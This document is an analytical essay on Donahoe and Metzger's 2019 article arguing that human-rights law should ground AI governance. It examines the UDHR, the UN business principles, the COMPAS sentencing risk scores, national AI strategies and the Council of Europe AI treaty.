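# Donahoe and Metzger's "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights" (Journal of Democracy, 2019)

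## The authors, their institute and the debate in early 2019

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* is an article by Eileen Donahoe and Megan MacDuffee Metzger on how societies should govern artificial intelligence (AI). It appeared in the *Journal of Democracy* in April 2019 (volume 30, number 2, pages 115–126). They claim that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR) and the treaties and principles built on it already supply a moral foundation for AI governance, so no new one is needed, and that the remaining task is to work out how to apply it.

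### The authors and the Global Digital Policy Incubator

Donahoe was a technology litigator in Silicon Valley early in her career and holds a law degree and a doctorate in ethics and social theory, according to the Carnegie Council's biography, *Eileen Donahoe*. President Obama made her the first US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, where she served from 2010 to 2013. She then became director of global affairs at Human Rights Watch, where she focused especially on digital rights, cybersecurity and internet governance. By 2019 she was executive director of Stanford University's Global Digital Policy Incubator (GDPi).

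Metzger, GDPi's associate director for research, studied protest. As a doctoral student at New York University she did fieldwork in Ukraine in 2014, and she later presented *Tweeting Identity?* (2017), on the use of Ukrainian and Russian in tweets about the Euromaidan protests. The Sakıp Sabancı Center for Turkish Studies interviewed her in *Social Media in an Age of Polarized Politics* (2018), partly about what social media can do for the opposition in authoritarian states, an interest that carries over into the article.

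GDPi was a young institute, created by Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) as the successor to a programme that the political scientist Larry Diamond had started in 2009 to study how technology helps democratic movements. Besides doing research, it was meant to bring technologists, governments, companies and civil society groups together to draft norms and policies. In its announcement, *Hub for global digital policy launches at Stanford*, CDDRL listed "artificial Intelligence-based governance" as one of four fields of work and promised "new articulations of existing international human rights and humanitarian law", a phrase that would also describe the 2019 article quite well.

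The Global Digital Policy Incubator launched publicly on 6 October 2017, with Hillary Clinton as keynote speaker. Donahoe's introduction to the event report (Global Digital Policy Incubator, 2017) seems to conflict with the article. She called democratic values and human rights "sacrosanct", but wrote that past statements of them, giving the UDHR as one of two examples, "no longer meet the needs of our radically changed digitized ecosystem". Eighteen months later, she and Metzger wrote that AI's challenges "do not require new normative principles".

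The two positions are closer than the quotations suggest, since in both years she wanted to keep the values and rethink how to apply them. But in 2017 she thought the text of the Declaration had also fallen behind, whereas by 2019 she wanted to build on it. Donahoe and Metzger do not discuss the change, but one possible reason, found in their article, is that a text negotiated in the politics of 2019 would probably be weaker than the one from 1948.

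### What the human-rights framework consists of

The UN General Assembly adopted the UDHR on 10 December 1948. Its 30 articles cover civil and political rights, such as life, privacy and free speech, and economic and social rights, such as work and education. Because it is a declaration, it "does not directly create legal obligations for countries", according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *What is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights?*.

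Governments generally agreed from the outset that a treaty should turn the substance of the UDHR into law, as the legal scholar Christian Tomuschat explains in *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (2008). But they disagreed over whether one treaty could hold all of it. Western states argued that a government can respect free speech strictly and at once, whereas the right to work is more of a goal to move towards. That view won, and in 1952 the General Assembly ordered two separate drafts. It adopted the two covenants only on 16 December 1966, with no votes against either, and they came into force in 1976. One covers civil and political rights, and the other covers economic, social and cultural rights. Together with the UDHR, they form what the United Nations calls the International Bill of Human Rights.

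A covenant binds only the states that ratify it, and the two countries that matter most for AI have each ratified only one of the two. The United States has never ratified the economic and social covenant. China signed the civil and political one in 1998 but has not ratified it, as the advocacy group Human Rights in China notes in *UN Treaty Bodies and China*. This is awkward for the article because Donahoe and Metzger rely on rights from both covenants. For guidance on jobs lost to automation, they look to the rights to work and to an adequate standard of living, which are in the covenant the United States has not ratified. They look to privacy and free expression, which are in the one China has not ratified, for guidance on data collection and content algorithms.

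Enforcement is also weak in states that have ratified the civil and political covenant. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, examines regular reports from governments and can hear individual complaints, but its findings are not binding. Tomuschat considers the covenant's impact greatest at the national level, where drafters of new constitutions use it as a yardstick.

All of this law is addressed to states, but companies build most AI. The instrument for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs), which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Ruggie (2011) presented them in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* after six years as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject. The 31 principles fall into three groups. States have a duty to protect people from abuses by others, including businesses, companies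 have a responsibility to respect rights, and victims should have access to a remedy.

A state must take appropriate steps to "prevent, investigate, punish and redress" abuse. According to the commentary in Shift's *Pillar 1*, this duty is a standard of conduct, so a government is not automatically responsible for what a private firm does.

Saslow and Lorenz (2019), for example, cite an Amazon recruiting algorithm that showed bias against women in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*. Under the UNGPs, the state should have laws against discriminatory hiring and enforce them. The company should check its software for bias before and during use, consult the people affected, publish what it finds and repair any harm. A woman the software rejected should have somewhere to take her complaint.

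The UNGPs are not themselves binding. The state's duty rests on existing treaty law, while the company's responsibility is an expectation that it can ignore unless national law backs it up. Donahoe and Metzger blur this distinction a little when they write that firms have responsibilities "to respect and protect" rights, since under the UNGPs the duty to protect belongs to states. The distinction matters when something goes wrong and the state and the company blame each other.

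On 5 July 2012 the UN Human Rights Council (2012) affirmed in resolution 20/8 that "the same rights that people have offline must also be protected online". The legal blog Inside Privacy reported that more than 80 countries co-sponsored the resolution and that the Council, whose members then included China and Russia, adopted it by consensus. Both governments had opposed the idea beforehand. Donahoe, then the US ambassador to the Council, called the outcome "momentous" at a briefing with five fellow ambassadors, according to IP-Watch (2012).

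Donahoe and Metzger rely on this resolution to argue that a list of rights from 1948 still matters in the age of the web. It shows that governments were willing to say so in public. But governments can easily agree to a general principle, and Donahoe has written elsewhere that applying human-rights doctrine to digital life "has not been a simple move". Human-rights law assigns duties to states with borders, while the internet runs across those borders on platforms she calls "quasi-sovereigns".

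### The rush of ethics principles

Most people writing rules for AI in those years produced ethics principles, meaning voluntary statements of values, and did not start from any of these texts. In 2016 several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, a forum that also included civil society groups. That same year the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, began a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017 after a conference in California. Microsoft and Google had their own principles by 2018.

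Google's AI principles came out of employees' objections to Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department improve drone targeting with AI. The company published them in June 2018. They contain seven objectives and four things Google promised not to do. The Stanford Daily's *Conference focuses on responsible use of artificial intelligence, private sector practices* (2019) reported that one of the four was building technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

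So ethics and human rights overlapped more than the debate suggested. Google's ethics statement included human-rights law as one item on a list that Google had written and could revise. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says that many AI ethics documents include human rights as one aspect of ethics, while the Asilomar principles draw mainly on philosophy.

Donahoe and Metzger call these efforts valuable and object mainly that a company's principles do not bind anyone who took no part in writing them. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 published a harsher critique in the same month. It argued in *Governance with teeth* (2019) that such principles often fail to govern even the companies that write them. Microsoft, for instance, said that it had cut off some sales on the advice of its internal ethics committee, but outsiders could not learn which sales or why. Google appointed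 an ethics board and dissolved it within days, after protests that some members' views contradicted the company's own principles. ARTICLE 19 also cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, in which explicitly telling software engineers to consider a professional code of ethics while they worked had no "observed effect".

At a GDPi conference in April 2019, Kathy Baxter of the software company Salesforce presented a survey that also supports this. According to The Stanford Daily, 90 percent of respondents had created ethical tools for AI and 57 percent had used them.

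This is decent evidence that publishing a code does not change much by itself, but it doesn't show that human rights would do better. The experiment didn't test the UDHR, and the engineers might have ignored that too. ARTICLE 19 answers that human rights come with courts, case law and named duty-holders. That is a real advantage where a national law or constitution applies, but much less of one where only the UNGPs apply to a company.

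### Others making the same case

The human-rights alternative was already under discussion before Donahoe and Metzger's article appeared, and they did not claim it as their own. In April 2018 the researcher Mark Latonero organised a workshop on AI and human rights at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Van Veen and Cath (2018) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that its central question was why human rights are relevant to the debate on AI at all. A month later the digital-rights group Access Now and its partners launched the Toronto Declaration, on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. Data & Society and Access Now published reports that autumn, and Donahoe and Metzger cite both.

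In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Latonero offered human rights as a "North Star" for both the people who build AI and those who regulate it. He acknowledged that human-rights principles were not written as technical specifications, so lawyers and engineers would have to translate them together. He also wanted the UN to examine whether its existing mechanisms for monitoring and redress were adequate. In Access Now's report, *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Andersen put more weight on the law's "universal vocabulary" and its established forums, where weaker parties can confront stronger ones. She thought that many of AI's problems were old ones at a larger scale. Her recommendations start with data-protection law, followed by safeguards for government and private uses of AI, and more research.

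ARTICLE 19 gave the best example of what a rights approach adds. Companies were then under pressure to make facial recognition equally accurate for all racial groups. If they succeeded, the system would meet some technical definitions of fairness, and the police could use it to track everyone equally well. Applying a right to privacy means considering whether the tracking should happen at all, which a fairness test leaves out. The organisation still gave ethics a role, treating human rights as a minimum and ethical principles as aims beyond it.

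The philosopher Mathias Risse (2019), in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, focused less on rights as a solution than on the problems AI creates for them. These ranged from discriminatory algorithms in the short term to changes in work that could deprive many people of their standing as participants in society. Looking further ahead, he suggested that people might one day share the world with machines that surpass them in intellect and perhaps in morality too, though he called this highly speculative. Donahoe and Metzger mention such machines only to set them aside as a technology that "may never exist".

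Their article had a different audience from all of these. Latonero wrote for technology companies, governments, researchers and the UN, and ARTICLE 19 for people already working on ethics or technical fairness. The Journal of Democracy is edited for a general audience, and its readers include government analysts, political scientists and others who follow foreign policy. It was also a sympathetic venue. The National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a US foundation that supports democratic movements abroad, houses the Journal, though the editors make their own decisions. Donahoe has sat on the NED's board, and Diamond, the principal investigator at GDPi, co-edited the Journal's book series.

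The issue that carried the article also marked thirty years since the Tiananmen massacre and included an essay by the Malaysian politician Anwar Ibrahim titled "Confronting Authoritarianism". Donahoe and Metzger name misuse of AI by authoritarian regimes as perhaps the darkest worry of all. In a version for an NED blog, which Democracy Digest excerpted in *Reconciling artificial intelligence and human rights*, they add that some of these regimes are devoting "massive resources" to it. ARTICLE 19 also discussed China, but it focused on Google's plan for a censored search engine there, which it treated as a company betraying its own principles. Donahoe and Metzger worried that if governments negotiated a new global framework for AI, authoritarian ones would take part and might use the negotiations to move the world away from existing human-rights commitments.

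## The argument of the article, step by step

Donahoe and Metzger use "AI" broadly, for machines that go beyond their explicit programming and make choices much as people do. Their practical concern is that AI "automates decisions that people used to make". They argue that these decisions raise many worries, and that ethics principles address only some of them and bind almost nobody. They say the human-rights framework (the International Bill of Human Rights plus the UNGPs) addresses nearly all of these worries, and that governments have already agreed to it.

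### The layers of concern

Donahoe and Metzger begin with the fears they take least seriously, that machines will come to control society or that autonomous weapons will turn on their makers. They attribute both fears to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed human reasoning but does not yet exist. They add that experts cannot agree on what human intelligence is, let alone on whether a machine could surpass it. The article discusses AGI in one paragraph and does not mention it by name again.

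Donahoe and Metzger return to autonomous weapons four pages later, citing the right to life as a basis for dealing with weapons "that move beyond human control". They probably should not have discussed these weapons under AGI, since a weapon can kill the wrong person without general intelligence. AGI itself is harder for them to address, because the human-rights framework assigns every duty to a government or a company. Those duties could cover preventing a loss of control, but they would be of little use afterwards. Omitting this problem is reasonable in a twelve-page article, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a human-rights-based approach can address "the full range of societal concerns".

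Donahoe and Metzger next discuss disputed uses of AI, with facial recognition as the main example. In their notes, they mention a system in Delhi that helped trace 3,000 missing children in four days, and software that helps doctors diagnose a rare genetic disease. The same technology allows a state to watch law-abiding citizens constantly, as China already does in places. Microsoft employees, like Google's, revolted over plans to sell AI products to governments, and Microsoft executives asked for regulation of facial recognition. The authors see the dispute as being about who should judge such uses and on what basis.

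Other harms come from uses of AI that nearly everyone would call worthwhile. Biases in training data can grow "under the guise of objectivity". Companies train AI on personal data whether or not people have fully consented, and automation that makes an economy more efficient can also put people out of work.

The deepest worry is about human agency. A platform that selects information to suit a user's preferences may determine what that user learns, which undermines the free choice it was supposed to serve. In government, officials may be formally responsible for decisions whose basis they do not understand. Donahoe and Metzger note that several US jurisdictions already use AI in sentencing, parole, employment decisions and eligibility for social services. Most of the remaining argument builds on this worry, because human-rights law, unlike most ethics statements, is designed to hold officials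 to account.

### The case against ethics principles

Donahoe and Metzger have two objections to the ethics principles of the time. One is that none of them covers the whole range of risks. They list several efforts but do not show what any of them leaves out, so the reader has to take the objection on trust.

Their other objection, that such principles do not bind outsiders, is much stronger. But Google and Microsoft did not draft the UDHR either, and the UNGPs do not bind them. The difference is that governments agreed to both texts, and a government can pass laws that bind a company without its consent. The two texts' advantage therefore depends on governments passing such laws.

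### The four features

Donahoe and Metzger claim that the human-rights framework has four advantages: it puts the human person at the centre, covers the most pressing concerns, defines the roles of governments and companies, and is widely recognised around the world.

Putting the person at the centre is the weakest of these reasons to prefer human rights. The UDHR starts from human dignity, so anyone using it would have to ask what a system does to people, but so would anyone using the ethics efforts that Donahoe and Metzger have just described, which include Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute. They also write that the framework "will require assessments" of AI technologies. The UDHR contains no such requirement, and the UNGPs include assessments only as an expectation of companies.

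The argument about the division of roles is better supported. Donahoe and Metzger claim that no rival proposal sets out individuals' rights, governments' obligations and companies' responsibilities so fully, and the UNGPs are quite specific. Ruggie asks companies to check for harm, consult the people affected, track whether their response works, and report formally where the risks are severe.

Donahoe and Metzger give companies a duty to protect, and they also overstate what companies owe once harm has occurred. They write that firms must remedy violations when their products are involved. Under the UNGPs, a company should help remedy harm that it caused or contributed to. If a customer caused the harm and the company is linked to it only through its product, the company should try to prevent or reduce the harm but does not have to provide a remedy. That exception could matter a great deal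 for AI, where one company often builds the system and another party uses it to make decisions.

### Matching rights to concerns

Donahoe and Metzger match articles of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (UDHR, 1948) to problems with AI to show that the framework covers the main concerns. The table compares their list with the UDHR's text.

| UDHR articles | Concern in the 2019 article | Content of the UDHR text |
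|---|---|---|
| 2 | Biased data and unfair machine decisions, especially by governments | The Declaration's rights belong to everyone without distinction of race, sex, religion and so on |
| 3 | Autonomous weapons beyond human control, and an arms race to build them | Life, liberty and security of person |
| 8–11 | Transparency, fairness and accountability where AI affects rights | Remedy in national courts; no arbitrary detention; a fair and public hearing; presumption of innocence |
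| 12 | Loss of privacy and the protection of personal data | No arbitrary interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence |
| 19 | Algorithms that moderate and select online content | Freedom of opinion and expression, including seeking and receiving information through any media |
| 20–21 | Effects on human agency, civic groups and democratic processes | Peaceful assembly and association; taking part in government; genuine elections |
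| 23 and 25 | Workers displaced by AI | Work and protection against unemployment; an adequate standard of living, including social services |

Donahoe and Metzger mostly match their concerns about AI to the right articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with some slips. They describe Article 2 as a right to "equal protection and nondiscrimination", but equal protection of the law is in Article 7. Article 2 only bars discrimination in the rights that the Declaration lists, so Article 7 fits the government decisions they have in mind better, and adding it would fix the problem.

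The right to a remedy is a bigger problem for Donahoe and Metzger, who rely heavily on remedies. Article 8 covers violations of rights granted "by the constitution or by law", so on its own it offers little to someone whose country gives them no legal right against an automated decision.

In other places, the Universal Declaration supports Donahoe and Metzger's argument more than they realised. Article 23 mentions protection against unemployment. They also worry about AI deciding who is eligible for social services, which Article 25 covers, but they cite that article only when discussing lost jobs.

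A list like this also doesn't help when rights conflict. The system in Delhi helped protect missing children but somewhat reduced the privacy of everyone it scanned. Article 12 of the Declaration forbids only "arbitrary" interference with privacy, and Article 29 allows laws to limit rights for public order and the general welfare in a democratic society. Both the police and their critics could quote the Declaration, and someone would still have to decide whether the system went too far.

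### An application: risk scores in criminal sentencing

Donahoe and Metzger mention sentencing and cite ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* in a note, but they do not work through a case, so the application here is this report's own.

COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using 137 questions answered by the defendant or from criminal records. None is about race, but one is about whether a parent ever went to jail. Wisconsin gave the scores to judges at sentencing. The error rates come from Broward County in Florida, where judges saw the scores only before trial, so they show the tool's errors but not its effect on sentences in Wisconsin.

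ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* followed 7,214 people for two years and counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The table gives the results for Black and white defendants.

| Result over two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, as measured by a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positives) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
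| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend (false negatives) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

Using such a score at sentencing engages the right to liberty in Article 3, which Donahoe and Metzger omit from their summary of that article. It also engages equal protection (Article 7), remedy (8), freedom from arbitrary detention (9) and a fair hearing (10). The presumption of innocence in Article 11 matters more at a bail hearing than at sentencing, by which point the court has already convicted the defendant.

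The state has the greatest responsibility, because its own judge decides whether to take away someone's liberty. Under the UNGPs, a government keeps its human-rights obligations when it contracts with a company for services that affect rights, and it should arrange independent monitoring. Wisconsin did this poorly. ProPublica found that the state still had not completed a statistical validation of COMPAS four years after introducing it statewide in 2012. New York began a pilot in 2001 but did not publish a full evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation did not examine racial differences.

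As the vendor, Northpointe should have assessed the tool's effect on defendants before selling it, and again when courts began using it for a new purpose, sentencing. Tim Brennan, who co-founded the company and created the score, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing and had originally "wanted to stay away from the courts".

The company should also report on severe risks, but the UNGPs allow for legitimate commercial confidentiality, and Northpointe kept its calculations secret as proprietary. A defendant demanding the formula and a company refusing to give it could therefore both cite the UNGPs. Whether Northpointe owes a remedy is open to argument, because it depends on whether the company contributed to a harmful sentence or merely sold a tool that a court misused.

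Eric Loomis challenged the secrecy in court as a violation of his constitutional right to due process. The sentencing judge had cited his high COMPAS score, among other factors, in refusing probation. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court left his sentence in place and allowed judges to use the score with restrictions. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the court reasoned that Loomis could check and dispute the score itself, though not how the software arrived at it. The court also acknowledged that Wisconsin had not calibrated the tool for its own population, as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reported.

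Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, had more success contesting his sentence. After seeing his scores, the judge rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and sentenced him to two years in state prison. After Brennan, the software's inventor, testified, the judge cut this to 18 months and said he would probably have given that without COMPAS. This is close to what an effective remedy should look like, but it required a public defender who called Brennan as a witness.

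The mapping helps least with the error rates. A defendant could argue that COMPAS violates equal protection because it wrongly flagged Black people almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe disputed ProPublica's findings. So did Flores and colleagues, who argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS itself to be biased. The last row of the table partly supports them, since a higher-risk label meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

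Unfortunately no adjustment could satisfy everyone. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities constrain each other:

False-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false-negative rate)

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend and PPV is the predictive value. Suppose COMPAS had its overall predictive value (61.4 percent) and overall false-negative rate (37.4 percent) for both groups. Because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, the formula gives false-positive rates of about 42 percent and 26 percent, respectively. When the groups' measured reoffense rates differ, an imperfect score must be unequal on at least one of these three measures.

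The choice affects prison sentences. If a judge gave twelve months to everyone labelled higher risk and no prison time to anyone else (a rule that Wisconsin's court forbids), Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.4 months, compared with 2.8 months for white defendants in the same position.

For detention, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favours equal false-positive rates, because each false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. This is sensible, but Article 7 does not require it, and Wisconsin's court did not require it when applying due process. Equalising the rates can also create a new problem. In one of the work's own examples, a lower threshold for one group equalises the rates by wrongly flagging more people in that group. Two defendants with the same score could then receive different labels because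 of their race, which itself looks like an equal-protection problem.

Better data might reduce the dilemma. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that the data record arrests rather than crimes, so biased policing can distort the base rates. They estimate that being Black raises a person's COMPAS score by 12 to 19 percent, other things being equal, though any such estimate depends on measuring those other things properly. If they are right, part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent may reflect policing rather than behaviour. But a court has to work with the scores it has, and it would have to choose which error to equalise without guidance from the UDHR.

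### The political argument

The remaining advantage of the human-rights framework is global recognition, which Donahoe and Metzger use to argue against replacing it. They expect that if most countries commit to a human-rights-based approach, more reluctant countries will follow. They expect a newly negotiated framework to offer weaker protection, which authoritarian governments might prefer, and they want democratic governments to "vehemently resist" any move away from human-rights norms.

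Donahoe and Metzger's prediction that a new text would be weaker is plausible, but they give no example of a negotiation that went this way. It is also an argument against replacing the UDHR, whereas a treaty on AI could add to it by restating the existing rights and attaching new duties to them. They want something similar, since they call on the international community to develop "mechanisms of accountability" with clear consequences for governments and companies that fail to comply. The governments they distrust would also have a say in any global version of these mechanisms.

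Their description of the recognition itself also contains a tension. They write that the framework "rests on decades of global consensus", yet they say that states interpret and implement it "in vastly different ways", and they do not claim that any state fully complies. They answer that even governments with no real commitment to human rights tend to describe their conduct in those terms. They are a little more cautious in the shorter version that Democracy Digest excerpted, where they write that a new ethical framework is "unlikely to match" the standing of human rights. In the Journal, they write that none "can match" it.

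Their answer works for some purposes. If a government says it respects privacy, its critics can hold it to that without first persuading it to value privacy. But agreeing that privacy matters does not settle whether putting facial recognition cameras on every street is an arbitrary interference with it. China and a European democracy could both endorse Article 12 and reach opposite conclusions, and most decisions about AI are that specific.

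### The practical proposals

Donahoe and Metzger accept that the work of applying the principles is unfinished, and they collect proposals from people already doing it. They start with transparency about decision-making algorithms in government and business. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, had urged platforms to explain how AI selects what users see and to let users opt out. His proposal is the most concrete in the article, because Twitter had just made it easy to switch to a chronological timeline.

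Donahoe and Metzger also want companies to carry out human-rights impact assessments while a product is in development, and they recommend Microsoft's as a model. This is part of human rights by design, which they explain as asking what a technology will mean for the rights "of the people who use it". That wording is too narrow, because judges and corrections officers use COMPAS, but the rights at stake are the defendant's. The UNGPs' phrase "potentially affected groups" is better, since an assessment on those terms would have had to consider defendants before Wisconsin introduced the tool.

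Donahoe and Metzger recommend that governments scrutinize what private companies do with AI more closely and take more care over what public bodies buy and how they use it. Wisconsin's experience suggests this is sound advice, but they don't say who should check a purchase or who could block it. On remedies, they say that violations must have consequences, that victims must have redress, and that preventing the damage is "better still", but they leave the choice of court or regulator to others.

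Donahoe and Metzger give more space to education. They want technical training for policy makers, human-rights training for technologists, and both subjects for all students. They also want computer scientists to work with philosophers, international lawyers and policy experts on how to apply human rights. The choice between error rates in COMPAS is a good example of why, since a lawyer might not know the choice exists and an engineer has no authority to make it.

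## What GDPi, governments and companies did next, 2019–2026

Donahoe and Metzger wanted governments to commit "more explicitly" to a human-rights-based approach, and they expected reluctant countries to follow once most had done so. They repeated the case in a shorter 2019 piece for Power 3.0, the NED's blog. Democracy Digest's summary of that piece presents the four advantages of the human-rights framework almost unchanged, but its emphasis is more geopolitical. It opens with concern about AI around the world, rather than in democratic societies as the Journal article does, and moves straight to authoritarian regimes. When Metzger next wrote on the subject, she kept the blog version's more cautious wording about new ethical frameworks.

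### The review of national AI strategies

Metzger next studied national AI strategies, which are plans for how a country will fund, use and regulate AI. More than 25 governments and regional organisations had published one by early 2020. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2020) examined how far human rights figured in these plans. Canada's foreign ministry commissioned the study. Charles Bradley and Richard Wingfield worked at Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights organisation.

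They read every strategy that governments had formally adopted before 1 January 2020, except Poland's, which they could not get in English. That left 29 national strategies and two regional ones, from the EU and the Nordic-Baltic states. They looked for explicit references to human rights, ethical or "human-centric" language used instead, mentions of particular rights, and concrete steps to protect those rights. They also interviewed seven human-rights defenders and experts on AI governance.

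Most of the strategies mentioned human rights, but usually only in passing, and India's was the only one outside Europe to mention them. Several Asian governments wrote instead about ethical or human-centric AI, and rarely defined those terms. Bradley and colleagues point out that "human-centric" could mean that people's rights come first, or merely that a human takes part at each stage. So putting the human person at the centre, which Donahoe and Metzger listed first among the advantages of human rights, does little unless a government also specifies which rights that person has.

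The table shows how many strategies engaged with particular rights. For Australia and Malta, Bradley and colleagues used separate ethics documents that those countries' strategies refer to.

| Right | Strategies (of 31) | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 14 | Mostly European, plus Australia, China, India, Qatar and South Korea |
| Equality and non-discrimination | 12 | Australia, the EU and ten European states |
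| Effective remedy | 4 | Australia, Denmark, Malta, the Netherlands |
| Freedom of thought, expression and access to information | 3 | France, the Netherlands, Russia |
| Work | 2 | France, Russia |

Only four governments dealt with remedies, and Australia counts only because its document covers holding humans responsible.

Many strategies had a whole section on the future of work, some with fairly specific plans for retraining, but only the French and Russian ones treated work as a right. Finland's first strategy mentioned predictions of fewer and worse jobs, then dismissed them in the next sentence without evidence. Bradley and colleagues rightly object to this, but it is less clear that leaving out the word "right" does much harm, since a good retraining programme helps displaced workers whether or not the government cites Article 23.

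Counting mentions of rights is a poor measure of commitment. Russia's strategy made protecting human rights an obligatory principle and China's mentioned privacy, although Freedom House had rated Russia 20 out of 100 for political freedom and China 11. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that some governments may include the language of rights only to make a strategy look legitimate.

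Firm commitments would be better evidence, but few governments made them. Denmark came closest, with a strategy that set out six principles, including self-determination and dignity, and attached actions to them, such as creating a data ethics council and clarifying legal responsibility for AI. The Dutch government had commissioned research, including a Tilburg University study of facial recognition and privacy. Germany emphasised the importance of human rights, and Norway wanted to "lead the way" in AI that respects them. Stanford HAI's *Governments Aren't Yet Serious About AI's Risk to Human Rights* (2020) singles out the same four governments but adds that none had turned its commitments into a concrete and systematic plan. That criticism seems slightly unfair to Denmark, given the actions in its strategy.

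Bradley and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Some governments do not care much about human rights in any area of policy. Others do, but fear losing economic or military advantage if they restrict AI. Still others may not know what a strategy that respects rights would look like.

For this last group, the study includes an assessment tool that covers thirteen common parts of a strategy, from research funding to foreign policy. It recommends discussing rights in each part rather than only in a chapter on ethics. A section on health care, for instance, should cover the privacy and discrimination risks of medical AI as well as the prospect of better treatment. The study also recommends that governments bring human-rights experts into the drafting and promote human rights in international negotiations.

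The most useful recommendations deal with enforcement, which the 2019 article had left vague. A government could tie research funding to the outcome of a human-rights impact assessment, or set conditions on the AI that public bodies buy. To provide remedies, it should check whether existing courts, data-protection authorities and equality bodies can handle complaints about AI, and train their staff or change the law if they cannot. These recommendations are still fairly general, but they at least identify institutions that a person could go to.

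Bradley and colleagues also gave ethics a larger role than the article did. They cited the article and repeated the four advantages it claims for human rights, but called human rights "the floor" on which other approaches can build. They acknowledged the argument that human rights alone are too limited, since ideas such as professional responsibility have no obvious counterpart in human-rights law. Their position is close to ARTICLE 19's and easier to defend than Donahoe and Metzger's claim that human rights cover the full range of concerns.

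In the second edition, Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021) extended the study to strategies adopted before 1 March 2021. More than 40 governments and regional organisations had published one by then, but the main findings were the same, and often worded identically. In a new regional chapter, they reported that Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay emphasised human rights throughout their strategies, whereas the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar concentrated on attracting business. The strategies of 24 European countries generally gave more space to economic benchmarks than to rights, perhaps because governments assumed that EU documents already covered rights.

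### When a government may limit a right

Neither the article nor the review's main text explains how to decide cases where rights conflict. The review says only that governments may restrict rights when two of them conflict or under other "clearly defined conditions". Donahoe named the conditions as "necessity, proportionality, and legality" when Stanford HAI interviewed her about the review in June 2020. She already knew of them in 2019, when a note in the article cited a set of principles on surveillance called *Necessary and Proportionate*, but the article does not apply them.

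Necessity means the measure is needed to deal with a genuine public danger. Proportionality means the benefit justifies the intrusion and no less intrusive alternative would do. The interview explains legality as whether the government's goal is legitimate, but in human-rights law that is a separate condition. Legality normally means that a clear and public law authorises the measure.

These tests would have improved the article's treatment of facial recognition. In the Delhi case, finding missing children is clearly a legitimate aim, but a court would still have to check that a law allowed the police to scan faces, that they could not have found the children by a less intrusive method, and that they did not keep the images for other purposes. Donahoe made a similar point about digital contact tracing during the coronavirus pandemic. She said many people would accept it to slow the disease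 but would object if immigration or law enforcement agencies also received the data.

These tests force a government to give reasons that someone else can check, but people can still disagree about the answers. They would not have settled which of COMPAS's error rates Wisconsin should equalise. Washington State had just passed a law requiring agencies that use facial recognition to have transparency and accountability measures and to test for racial bias, and civil rights advocates thought it too weak.

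### Donahoe's government post and GDPi's current work

Donahoe later joined the Biden administration as the State Department's special envoy for digital freedom. She has since returned to GDPi as an affiliated scholar, and her Stanford biography describes her as its co-founder. The biography lists four current research priorities: international trends in AI governance, technical methods for aligning AI with democratic norms, the development of digital authoritarianism, and blockchain and AI tools that support democracy.

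The work on technical methods is the biggest change since 2019. Donahoe and Metzger asked engineers to consider human rights while building a product, but offered no method for making an AI system respect those rights. GDPi still includes human rights in its general mission but does not name them in any of the four priorities. Donahoe's recent work includes a February 2026 article, *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards*.

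### The Council of Europe's convention

The strongest evidence for the article's political forecast is a treaty adopted in May 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that it was the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. The treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and is open to countries outside Europe. Donahoe and Metzger had named the organisation's human-rights commissioner, Dunja Mijatović, as a leading advocate of their approach.

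The article predicted that a newly negotiated global framework would be weaker. The convention is not a fair test of that prediction, because it was not negotiated globally and it adds to existing rights instead of replacing them.

The treaty still has weaknesses, and authoritarian governments cannot be responsible for all of them, since most of the signatories are democracies. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. These exceptions cover autonomous weapons and probably much state surveillance, both main concerns in the article.

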